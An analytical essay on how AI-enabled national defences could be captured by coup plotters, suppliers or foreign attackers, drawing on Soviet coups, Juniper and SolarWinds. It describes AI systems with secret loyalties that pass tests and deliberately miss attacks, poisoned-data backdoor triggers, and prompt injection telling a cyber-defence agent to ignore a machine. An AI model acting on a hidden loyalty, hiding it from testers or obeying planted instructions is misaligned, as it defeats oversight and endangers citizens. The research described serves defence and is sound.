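The briefcase is the most troubling case because a machine that activated it for the plotters might have been following the rules. Soviet procedure was to activate a backup briefcase for the vice-president if Gorbachev died or left office. Tsypkin thinks the officers held back because the plotters' power looked uncertain and there was little reason to trust Yanaev, who was drunk throughout the coup. A machine that accepted the announcement of Gorbachev's illness could have activated the backup without weighing either concern.

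Yazov was reluctant to order a massacre, and he also had to worry that his troops might refuse or change sides. With obedient machines he would still have been reluctant, but he would have had one less reason to stop.

### A defence loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar generalise this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They argue that one person or a very small group could seize a country, even an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

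The most direct route is to replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly puts its leader first. This can happen without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government in a tense rivalry hurries to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably argue for this kind of obedience, and in a crisis few people will want to delay delivery to contest it.

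Plotters could use a missile shield to close the airspace over a capital by having it treat every aircraft that took off without permission as hostile. A cyber-defence agent with administrator rights would be more useful to them. It could lock judges, journalists and generals out of their accounts and cut the links between army units, while its logs recorded a successful response to an intrusion. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by making victory look inevitable, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Controlling communications helps plotters do both. An automated defence could therefore fill the role of the KGB's telephone exchange more easily than that of its commando unit, Alpha, and plotters would still need soldiers or robots to arrest politicians and hold the streets.

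An insider could turn an automated national defence against its own country by changing what it classifies as hostile, without adding any visible weapons. Someone building a private army would have to explain its purpose, but a national defence already has a budget, access to everything it protects and a reason to watch the country's own territory.

Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens. The ban would suit robot soldiers fighting abroad, but a shield operates within the country much of the time. The suggested rule allows for this with an exception for foreign invaders, which an insider could exploit just by labelling a politician's aircraft as an invader. The ban helps even less with cyber-defence, since most of the accounts a national system can block belong to the country's own people.

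### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately given it a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy, who works for an institution while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to create one.

Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. The executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, which may be legal. Those models then build the same loyalty into their successors. Years later the company supplies the AI that designs or runs a country's defences. The armed forces test it thoroughly, but by then it may be skilled at passing tests despite its hidden loyalty. If the company is far ahead of everyone else, outsiders may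 be unable to examine its models properly.

In early 2025 Forethought judged that planting hidden behaviour in a prominent model unnoticed would be very hard, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. Researchers had planted such behaviour in experiments, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Automating AI research makes such a plot easier by removing the people who might report it.

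A secretly loyal defence could help insiders without attacking anyone. It could ignore one intruder, or fail to stop one missile, and otherwise perform perfectly. Every real defence misses some attacks, so investigators would find it hard to tell a deliberate miss from an accidental one.

Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the full history of the code that produced it. It also wants different teams to control different stages of development. Another proposal is to take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the model, and keep copies in several safe places. The fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

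Forethought recommends keeping a last-resort remote off-switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation. The operators who deactivated the Soviet briefcases seem to have had something like this. It worked because the operators were willing to use it and the plotters did not control it.

### Exclusive access

A small group could also keep the most powerful AI abilities for itself. Forethought expects companies and governments to restrict access to dangerous abilities such as hacking, for good reasons, while their most senior people demand exemptions. These leaders could then break into many military systems at once, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and reused the same software.

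The managers of a national cyber-defence would have some of this advantage from the start. Their system has to search the country's computers for flaws to fix them. Whoever reads its findings first knows how to break into every machine that hasn't been repaired yet. Forethought therefore wants several independent parties to monitor even defensive use of these abilities.

Exclusive access to warnings could be just as useful. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly carries out a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign government and takes emergency powers. A leader who controlled the national defence might need only a false report of an attack, if nobody else could see the sensor data.

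The plotters of 1991 told a simpler lie, that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. The off-duty briefcase officers heard this on a borrowed radio, but they knew he was well and due to fly to Moscow that day. If a legislature and the courts had their own access to a defence's data, they could likewise notice an invented attack.

### The supplier as an insider

A company that builds and maintains a defence can keep control of part of it long after the government has paid. The United States relies heavily on SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company run by Elon Musk. SpaceX has a role in most of the main parts of the American missile shield, though Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) overstates the company's share by describing SpaceX as building nearly every layer.

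SpaceX has a $4.16 billion contract for satellites that track airborne targets, with the first constellation due by 2028, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*. The command's *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity* describes a second SpaceX contract, worth $2.29 billion, for the orbital network that will connect sensors to weapons. The Space Force does not link either contract to Golden Dome in these announcements, but a shield with weapons in orbit would need both kinds of satellite.

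SpaceX is also one of twelve companies developing prototype space-based interceptors, according to Capaccio (2026) in *SpaceX, Anduril among companies to win Golden Dome contracts*. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that SpaceX would join the group writing Golden Dome's operating system.

The Space Force says it will not depend on a single provider. Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards* announces $615 million for three companies other than SpaceX to develop different ways of tracking airborne targets. SpaceX still has 87 percent of the money from the two rounds of awards. Its rivals may also need its rockets, which accounted for about 94 percent of American orbital launches in 2025 and roughly 90 percent so far in 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress*).

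SpaceX has already limited an army's use of its service during a war. Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, the company's satellite internet network, after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had never meant Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent it. Musk has also said he turned down a Ukrainian request for coverage near Crimea before a planned attack on Russian ships.

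A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), cites three unnamed people who said that Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage around Kherson and in some other areas in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian officials said that surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed, although Ukraine later recaptured the area. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk had written a few months before the report that "we would never do such a thing".

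The three sources believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, as did some senior American officials. Cutting the service may have been prudent. Senator Jack Reed, quoted by Fortune (2023), objected that no private citizen should "have the last word" on American security. The people affected also could not tell what had happened. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, and troops did not know whether the cause was a technical fault or sabotage.

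Musk could stop an army from firing by cutting off Starlink, but he could not make it fire. He was also entitled to run his company's network, so his power over it was not capture in the full sense. A supplier that wrote a shield's command software could do much more, including changing what the shield classified as hostile.

A government cannot easily punish a supplier it cannot replace. In 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to orbit. Before he withdrew the threat, NASA's lawyers considered whether it counted as notice to end the contract. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 have promised to investigate Musk's companies, including the limits on Starlink in Ukraine. Novelly reports that the government will probably have no substitute for SpaceX on critical missions for years.

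Forethought recommends buying autonomous weapons from enough companies that no single one could enable a coup by corrupting its own products. Those companies would also have to use AI from different developers, or one developer could corrupt all their products. But with more suppliers, there are also more people who might try to corrupt the weapons. If each supplier has a 1 percent chance of planting a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one of five does so is nearly 5 percent. Dividing the work among five suppliers therefore helps only if controlling a fifth of the system isn't enough to seize power. That may be true of interceptors, but it is unlikely to be true of a network that every sensor and weapon has to use.

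### Who decides what is lawful

The obvious remedy is to build defences that refuse illegal orders. Military AI in use today follows instructions and leaves its operators to judge whether they are legal, but Forethought wants future autonomous systems to refuse illegal orders even when a commander insists that they are legal. A machine that did this reliably would have advantages over soldiers, since threats of execution, like those made against Alpha's commanders, would not work on it.

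In a coup, both sides usually claim to be the lawful government. In October 1993 President Yeltsin was fighting the same Russian parliament that had sheltered him two years earlier. He had dissolved it, the Constitutional Court had ruled against him, and the deputies had named his vice-president acting president. Grachev, by then his defence minister, recalls in *The Army and the Putsch of 1993*, an interview with Aven and Kokh, that Yeltsin promised him a written order to attack but never supplied one. Grachev attacked anyway. Tank officers obeyed him "implicitly" and fired inert shells into the parliament building, and paratroopers stormed it. Nine of his men died. Aven mentioned estimates of 200 to 400 dead among the defenders, and Grachev said that nobody had counted them.

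A machine that deferred to the Constitutional Court would have refused to fire, while one that deferred to the president would have fired. Forethought considers three ways to settle such conflicts and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers a hidden power over it.
- It could follow a court or committee. People would ignore a court that declared itself the government, but a completely deferential machine would obey, so the court could stage the coup.
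- It could interpret the law for itself, in which case someone might find a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

As a fallback, Forethought suggests testing the system on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before using it. This is sensible, but testing cannot settle who is president when people in the country disagree about it.

A defensive system can avoid part of the problem, because shooting down one incoming missile rarely raises a constitutional question. A plotter would most need to change whom the system treats as an enemy or who may command it, and those changes can usually wait an hour or a day. A government could let the system decide individual shots but require several officials to approve any change to its rules, with time for a court to object. Forethought proposes something similar for large groups of autonomous weapons.

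### Whether existing checks are enough

Democracies already restrain their leaders with laws, audits and divided authority, and an automated defence could have the same restraints. But dividing authority works only if the people who share it are independent. During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters disabled one of the country's three nuclear briefcases, and one plotter held another. Pavel Grachev, Russia's defence minister, was sure of the army in 1993 because he had chosen its commanders. He said, "I had appointed my friends to those positions." If officials owe their jobs to the same leader, requiring several of them to approve an order may be no safer than requiring one.

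Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. But it argues that some, such as conditions in a supplier's contract, would be hard for a leader to remove alone, and that many people seize power only when an easy chance appears. This seems right, though incomplete. Kryuchkov could isolate the president with a few telephone calls because the KGB already ran the lines. Yeltsin later broke the KGB into several agencies, and under Vladimir Putin the president's communications and bodyguards remained outside the main security service.

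Human soldiers are not an especially reliable check either. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which depended on people obeying the plotters. How soldiers compare with machines depends partly on how many units a plotter needs. If a coup needs twenty commanders, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of obeying, all twenty will obey only 12 percent of the time. If one AI model runs all twenty units and has the same 90 percent chance of obeying, the plotter gets all twenty 90 percent of the time.

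But a plotter who needs only three of the twenty units can look for willing commanders. If each commander has a 10 percent chance of obeying, there is a 32 percent chance that at least three will. If all the units share one model with the same chance of obeying, the plotter's chance is 10 percent. A model that almost always refuses could therefore protect a country better than its officers do. But a plotter with a private copy of the model could try thousands of pretexts on it and would need only one to work. Nobody could have tested the order to storm the parliament on Alpha's officers without alerting them.

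## How foreign attackers could take over a defence

Coup plotters usually have some lawful access to the defences they misuse, but a foreign intelligence service has to break in from outside. Defensive software is often the best way in because it can monitor most of a network and change much of it. Customers also install its updates quickly, since delay is dangerous, and few of them ever examine its code. An intruder inside this software can reach almost any part of the network, rather than just the records a payroll program would expose, and may also control the alarm meant to detect the break-in.

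### The Juniper firewall

The American company Juniper Networks, whose customers included the US government, sold NetScreen firewalls that also encrypted traffic between sites. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in the firewalls' operating system. For *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software to work out what had happened.

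Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can guess. The firewalls produced theirs with Dual EC, a generator that the NSA had designed. It uses two fixed public values, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*, and it derives its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. Someone who knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* can recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

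*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives them the next secret number, which lets them predict everything the generator produces afterwards. No one has publicly shown that they can work out *d* from *P* and *Q* alone, but whoever chooses *Q* can arrange to know *d*.

By September 2012, an intruder had got into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another, presumably one whose *d* they knew. The firewalls tested the generator by comparing its output with a stored answer, so the intruder changed that answer too. Juniper shipped these small changes in its official releases for more than three years. During that time, anyone who had the *d* for the new *Q* and could record an encrypted connection could often read it. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by buying a firewall, installing a *Q* of their own and decrypting three kinds of test connection.

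Testing the output could not have revealed the change, because the numbers look equally random with either *Q* to anyone who does not know *d*. Reading the code could have raised suspicion, but the code was misleading. In 2013, after press reports suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened Dual EC, Juniper assured customers that a second generator scrambled its output. But the second generator never ran, because the loop that should have run it used a counter that another routine had already set to its final value. An accredited laboratory certified the firewalls without noticing the bug, and several experienced researchers missed it even though they knew the routine probably had one.

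As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers introduced that bug in 2008, along with other changes that made the attack practical. The intruder of 2012 therefore only had to replace the *Q* in code that could already serve as a backdoor. Checkoway and colleagues do not name the intruder, and they could not tell whether anybody had known the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*. Juniper has never explained how it chose that *Q*, which its first repair restored.

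An automated defence depends on many constants of this kind, such as the speed above which a track counts as a missile. An intruder could change one with an equally small edit, and if they could also change the expected test results, the routine tests would still pass.

### The SolarWinds update

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors networks and manages the devices on them. Orion has the same kind of access as a security product, though it is not strictly one. EuRepoC (2024), a European project that tracks cyberattacks, notes that Orion's privileged place in a network lets hackers move to other systems unnoticed.

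Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered SolarWinds' network by early 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Russians first added harmless test code to Orion. In February 2020 they added a backdoor, a hidden way in. From late March to early June, SolarWinds unknowingly offered customers updates that contained it. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received the compromised updates.

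SolarWinds signed the updates digitally, which proves that a file came from the company and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. But Microsoft concluded that the intruders' code was added before the signing, so the updates containing the backdoor had a genuine signature. A tool that the intruders had hidden on the company's build machines inserted the code while Orion was being compiled, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that the developers suspected nothing.

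Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks. It then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic, and it checked for security tools and disabled some of them, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SolarWinds may have made this easier. Securonix's *Detecting SolarWinds / SUNBURST / ECLIPSER Supply Chain Attacks* points to SolarWinds' advice that customers exclude Orion's files from antivirus scans to avoid technical problems. Securonix sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in raising this, but SolarWinds now describes such exclusions as unnecessary.

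The intruders went on to exploit fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers, including nine federal agencies. That restraint probably helped them stay hidden. If each victim had a 2 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 100 would notice would be 87 percent, but with five victims it would be below 10 percent. FireEye, a security company, eventually detected an intruder on its own network in November 2020 and warned SolarWinds. An enemy that tried to take control of only one country's missile shield could be much harder to catch.

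The Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust* (2021) counts at least seven major attacks through software suppliers, besides SolarWinds, in the previous decade. It also stresses that Orion was only one of several routes the Russians used, so an agency that had never bought Orion could still have been breached.

### The American wiretap systems

US telephone companies maintain systems that the authorities use for court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, got into several of these companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement (2024) that the hackers had stolen call records, listened to a small number of people in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. Chinese officials deny it, ASIS International reports.

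A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents were under suspicion. Wiretaps were only one of several targets, according to a senior FBI official in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). As at Juniper, the hackers exploited access built for another purpose, which in this case was lawful.

### Stealing a model's weights

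A defence that runs on a large AI model gives foreign attackers something new to steal, the model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence partnerships. AI companies' security therefore affects national defence more each year.

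Stealing a copy of a defensive model does not give an enemy control of the original, which keeps running for its owner. But the enemy can rehearse an intrusion on the copy until it finds a disguise that the model fails to detect. It could also remove the copy's safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and use the copy to plan the attack.

In a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights.

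| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The report covers 38 distinct routes of attack, many of which have little to do with hacking. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the report's lead author, Nevo, gives examples that include bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired and an armed break-in.

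In a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as putting both companies below level 3. Either way, they could probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading companies at about level 3. It describes a breach in April 2026, when unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. This let them use the model but did not give them its weights.

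According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft could go unnoticed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Juniper took more than three years to find the changes in its code.

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation. US agencies say that six Chinese companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Different companies' models already make many of the same mistakes, so a trick that fools the imitation may well fool the original, though an exact copy would be more useful for rehearsing an attack.

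*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. That seems right for any model that guards a country, because the company would bear only a small part of the loss if an enemy stole the model. But governments could not simply order level 5 security today. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026, and it describes protection that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest states but is not guaranteed to.

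### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights may still be able to influence what it learns. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker might publish documents that train a model to have a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoor planted this way could serve some of the same purposes as a secret loyalty, without the help of anyone inside the company.

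In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

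A hundred poisoned documents failed to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

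The backdoor made the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and left them normal otherwise. That could be enough to disable a cyber-defence agent at a moment the attacker chose, but the backdoor did not make the models obey the attacker or pursue a goal. In smaller experiments, one backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during a later stage of training called fine-tuning, made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

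Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies add afterwards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Their largest model was also small by the standards of 2026. The study is strong evidence that a simple backdoor is easy to plant, but it only weakly supports the idea that an outsider could plant a useful one in a working defence.

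If somebody planted a backdoor in the model, testers would struggle to find its trigger by trying inputs. A trigger of ten random letters and digits has about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible forms, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 27,000 years. Filtering the data before training, or examining the model's internal activity, is more promising. Filtering matters most for a defence that keeps learning from the traffic it watches, because attackers produce some of that traffic.

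### Instructions hidden in what the system reads

The third new route, prompt injection, requires no access to the model or its training. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to examine as one stream of text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. A cyber-defence agent has to read emails, files and logs, some of which come from the attacker. The attacker could write in one of them that a certain machine is part of an approved test and should be ignored.

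*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test, a competition in which contestants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. Some talked to the agent, and others hid instructions in material it would read. Only about 3 percent of their 1.8 million attempts, or more than 60,000, got an agent to break its rules. But attackers can try repeatedly, and most agents showed most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others.

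The danger of a 3 percent success rate depends on how soon the defenders notice the failed attempts. If they notice one failed attempt in ten, the attacker has about a one in four chance of succeeding before being noticed. If they notice one in a hundred, the chance is more than three in four. An attacker who has stolen the weights can make all the failed attempts in private, so the defenders may see only the one that works.

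These were models from early 2025, and the contestants were competing for prizes, so the rate is a poor estimate for the agents of late 2026. This route is much less useful against a missile shield, which mainly processes radar and infrared signals rather than text. Operators of cyber-defences can limit the damage by preventing an agent that reads strangers' emails from changing which machines the defence ignores.

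### What an attacker could do with a captured defence

An attacker's simplest aim is to blind the defence. The SolarWinds intruders did this on a small scale. They switched off security-monitoring services and stopped some computers from keeping audit logs, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*.

An attacker could also use the defence against its owner. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers by accident, and an enemy who controlled a similar update channel could cause such a crash deliberately and sabotage the repair. GAO concluded that the SolarWinds intruders, who mainly wanted to spy, had "the ability to carry out far more destructive operations".

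If an intruder made the defence strike a third country instead, for example by shooting down a neighbour's airliner, the victim would blame the owner. The owner would say that hackers had done it, but a guilty government might say the same, and the intruder might have erased the logs that could show who was responsible.

An attacker may be able to provoke a war without controlling any weapons, by putting false data into a warning system. The exercise data of 1979 looked convincing even though nobody meant to deceive. An intruder can also undermine the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, by sending false data through a network they share so that both seem to report the same attack. Data taken directly from the sensors exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, but such data would help against an intruder only if the intruder could not alter them too.

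A third country is the most likely to want such a war, because it might hope to see two rivals weaken each other without having to fight. A state that faked an attack by itself would invite retaliation. No known case comes close to this. The Russian and Chinese operations were mainly espionage, so they are good evidence that states can get into trusted systems but much weaker evidence of what else states would do there. Using such access destructively usually reveals it, which gives a state reason to save it for a war.

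### Whether AI helps defenders more

AI also makes intrusions easier to find, because a program that recognises general signs of malice can catch something nobody has seen before. When CrowdStrike ran a machine-learning detector from September 2019 on the tool that inserted the SolarWinds backdoor, the detector flagged the file with high confidence, even though the intruders apparently created it about five months after the detector shipped. However, CrowdStrike was testing its own product on one file it already knew was malicious, and a detector is useful only if it does not also flag thousands of harmless files.

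Software could probably have caught the Juniper intrusion too. An AI reviewer that read every change to the code might have flagged that a constant and its test answer had changed together. A simpler tool might have been enough for the older bug. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that a standard check of which parts of a program run might have revealed that the second generator never ran. No company can afford to have experts reread all its code after every edit, but software can do it cheaply. AI systems found most of the planted flaws in the 2025 US government contest.

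Attackers can run the same searches, but a defender can run them first because it has the source code before the product is released. An attacker usually has to wait for the release or steal the code. The similarity between AI models makes one a poor check on another, but here it helps the defender. If the attacker's model overlooks the same flaws as the defender's, the attacker will find little once the defender has fixed everything its own model found.

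That advantage depends on the defender having a model at least as good as the attacker's and installing the repairs in time. A web service can repair itself within hours, but testing and installing a repair across a missile shield's satellites and remote launcher bases could take months. An enemy could use those months to look for the same flaw.

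## Why guarding against one failure can raise another

If a missile shield could install repairs within minutes, enemies would have little time to exploit a known flaw, but a bad repair would reach every launcher just as quickly. Most safeguards for automated defences similarly reduce one risk while increasing another. Governments have struggled with a similar problem since the 1950s, when they first had to decide how tightly to lock up their nuclear weapons.

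### Always and never

A country's nuclear weapons must always work when its legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Locking a bomb in a vault protects it from thieves, but also keeps the pilot who has to carry it from getting it quickly.

Members of the US Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found allied fighter planes loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off without authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A PAL sits inside the weapon and keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. Later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and ten tries, a thief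 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing right.

A coded lock that prevents unauthorized launches also prevents authorized ones if the code never arrives. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy kept coded locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War because radio contact with a submerged submarine is unreliable. As a result, a crew acting together could have launched without any code from shore.

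Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower allowed some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had begun and they could not reach him. An enemy could then no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

The number of people who must agree to an order also affects both halves of the dilemma. Suppose each of three officials has a 1 percent chance of approving an order they should refuse, and a 10 percent chance of being out of reach when needed. The table compares four rules, assuming the officials fail independently of one another.

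| Who must agree | Wrongful order succeeds | Proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official, acting alone | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 3% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of the three officials to approve an order lowers both risks compared with relying on one official, so guarding against one failure doesn't always raise the other. But the improvement depends on the officials being independent of one another. If an attack also has a 5 percent chance of cutting off all three at once, the chance that a proper order fails rises from 2.8 to about 7.7 percent. And if all three owe their jobs to the person giving the order, a wrongful order is far more likely to succeed than the table indicates.

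### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave any order, so they had Perimeter built. It entered service in 1985, and Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems.

According to Yarynich, the Soviet leadership could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system then used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shock waves and radiation, and checked whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the lines had failed, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to any surviving missiles.

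In Perimeter's original design, people made the last decision. The journalist David Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has never published the details, so outsiders can't check whether the officers still have a choice.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made accidental war less likely. A leader who receives a warning like the one of September 1983 has less reason to launch at once if retaliation will follow even after the leader's death. That is plausible, and it is an advantage over a force that has to launch on warning. But a few junior officers, with no word from Moscow, would have to decide whether to destroy another country. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could have met both conditions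 for giving them that power, by setting off sensors and cutting the lines. Protection against such a false trigger depended mostly on leaders leaving the system off in normal times.

Perimeter also gave its crew more power when the leadership went silent. In an automated defence this would be dangerous, because an intruder could expand the machine's authority by cutting the operators' communication lines.

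### What each safeguard costs

Six common safeguards involve similar trade-offs.

| Safeguard | Failure it makes less likely | Failure it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each action | False engagement | Acting too late in a heavy attack |
| Authority delegated in advance | Paralysis when leaders are dead or out of contact | Mistaken or unauthorised action by a subordinate or a machine |
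| Central off-switch | A misaligned or faulty system that keeps running | An enemy or plotter who turns off the whole defence |
| Several suppliers | Failure or blackmail by one company | A break-in through the weakest supplier, and parts that work badly together |
| Rapid updates | Attack through a known flaw | One bad update that disables everything |
| Hard limits on range or reach | Harm to other countries, by mistake or on purpose | Attacks from beyond the limit |

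The side effects matter least when delay or shutdown does little harm, as with DNA screening, where orders can wait. They matter more for a missile shield, because any shutdown during an attack is harmful.

A central off-switch lets operators stop a misaligned system, but an enemy who seizes that one switch can shut down the whole defence. Suppose operators need the switch in one year out of 1,000, and using it then prevents 1,000 units of harm, an average of one unit a year. If an enemy has a 1 in 500 chance each year of seizing the switch and attacking, and the undefended country would suffer 400 units of harm, the switch also adds an average of 0.8 units a year, so it reduces harm only slightly overall. If the enemy's chance were 1 in 400, the benefit would disappear. Separate switches for each region would limit what an enemy could gain by seizing one, but a misaligned system would keep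 running wherever operators were slow to act.

Designers must also choose what happens when the link to the operators fails. If the system carries on until someone tells it to stop, an intruder can prevent a shutdown by jamming the link. If it stops unless operators keep renewing its permission, jamming disables the defence. A compromise is to let the system do less when it loses contact, which is the opposite of Perimeter's rule. For example, a battery that lost contact could keep firing at missiles falling towards its city but hold fire on anything that might be an aircraft.

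A supplier may also be able to shut a system off, as Ukraine discovered with Starlink. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable the AI that American forces depend on, or materially change it without government approval. It also tells them to buy models from several vendors.

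This protects soldiers from losing their tools during a battle, but it removes a possible check on the government. In February and March, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. There is a good case against letting an unelected supplier veto military decisions. But a government that takes away a supplier's ability to switch off its tools needs some other outside check on its orders. The memorandum relies mainly on commanders and agency heads to obey the law.

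Rapid updates risk a CrowdStrike-style crash, and they also make old test results less useful. The tens of millions of trials needed to show that a classifier almost never mistakes harmless aircraft for threats apply only to the version that engineers tested. If the classifier changes every month, they have to repeat the trials or assume that the change did no harm, as CrowdStrike's customers did in July 2024.

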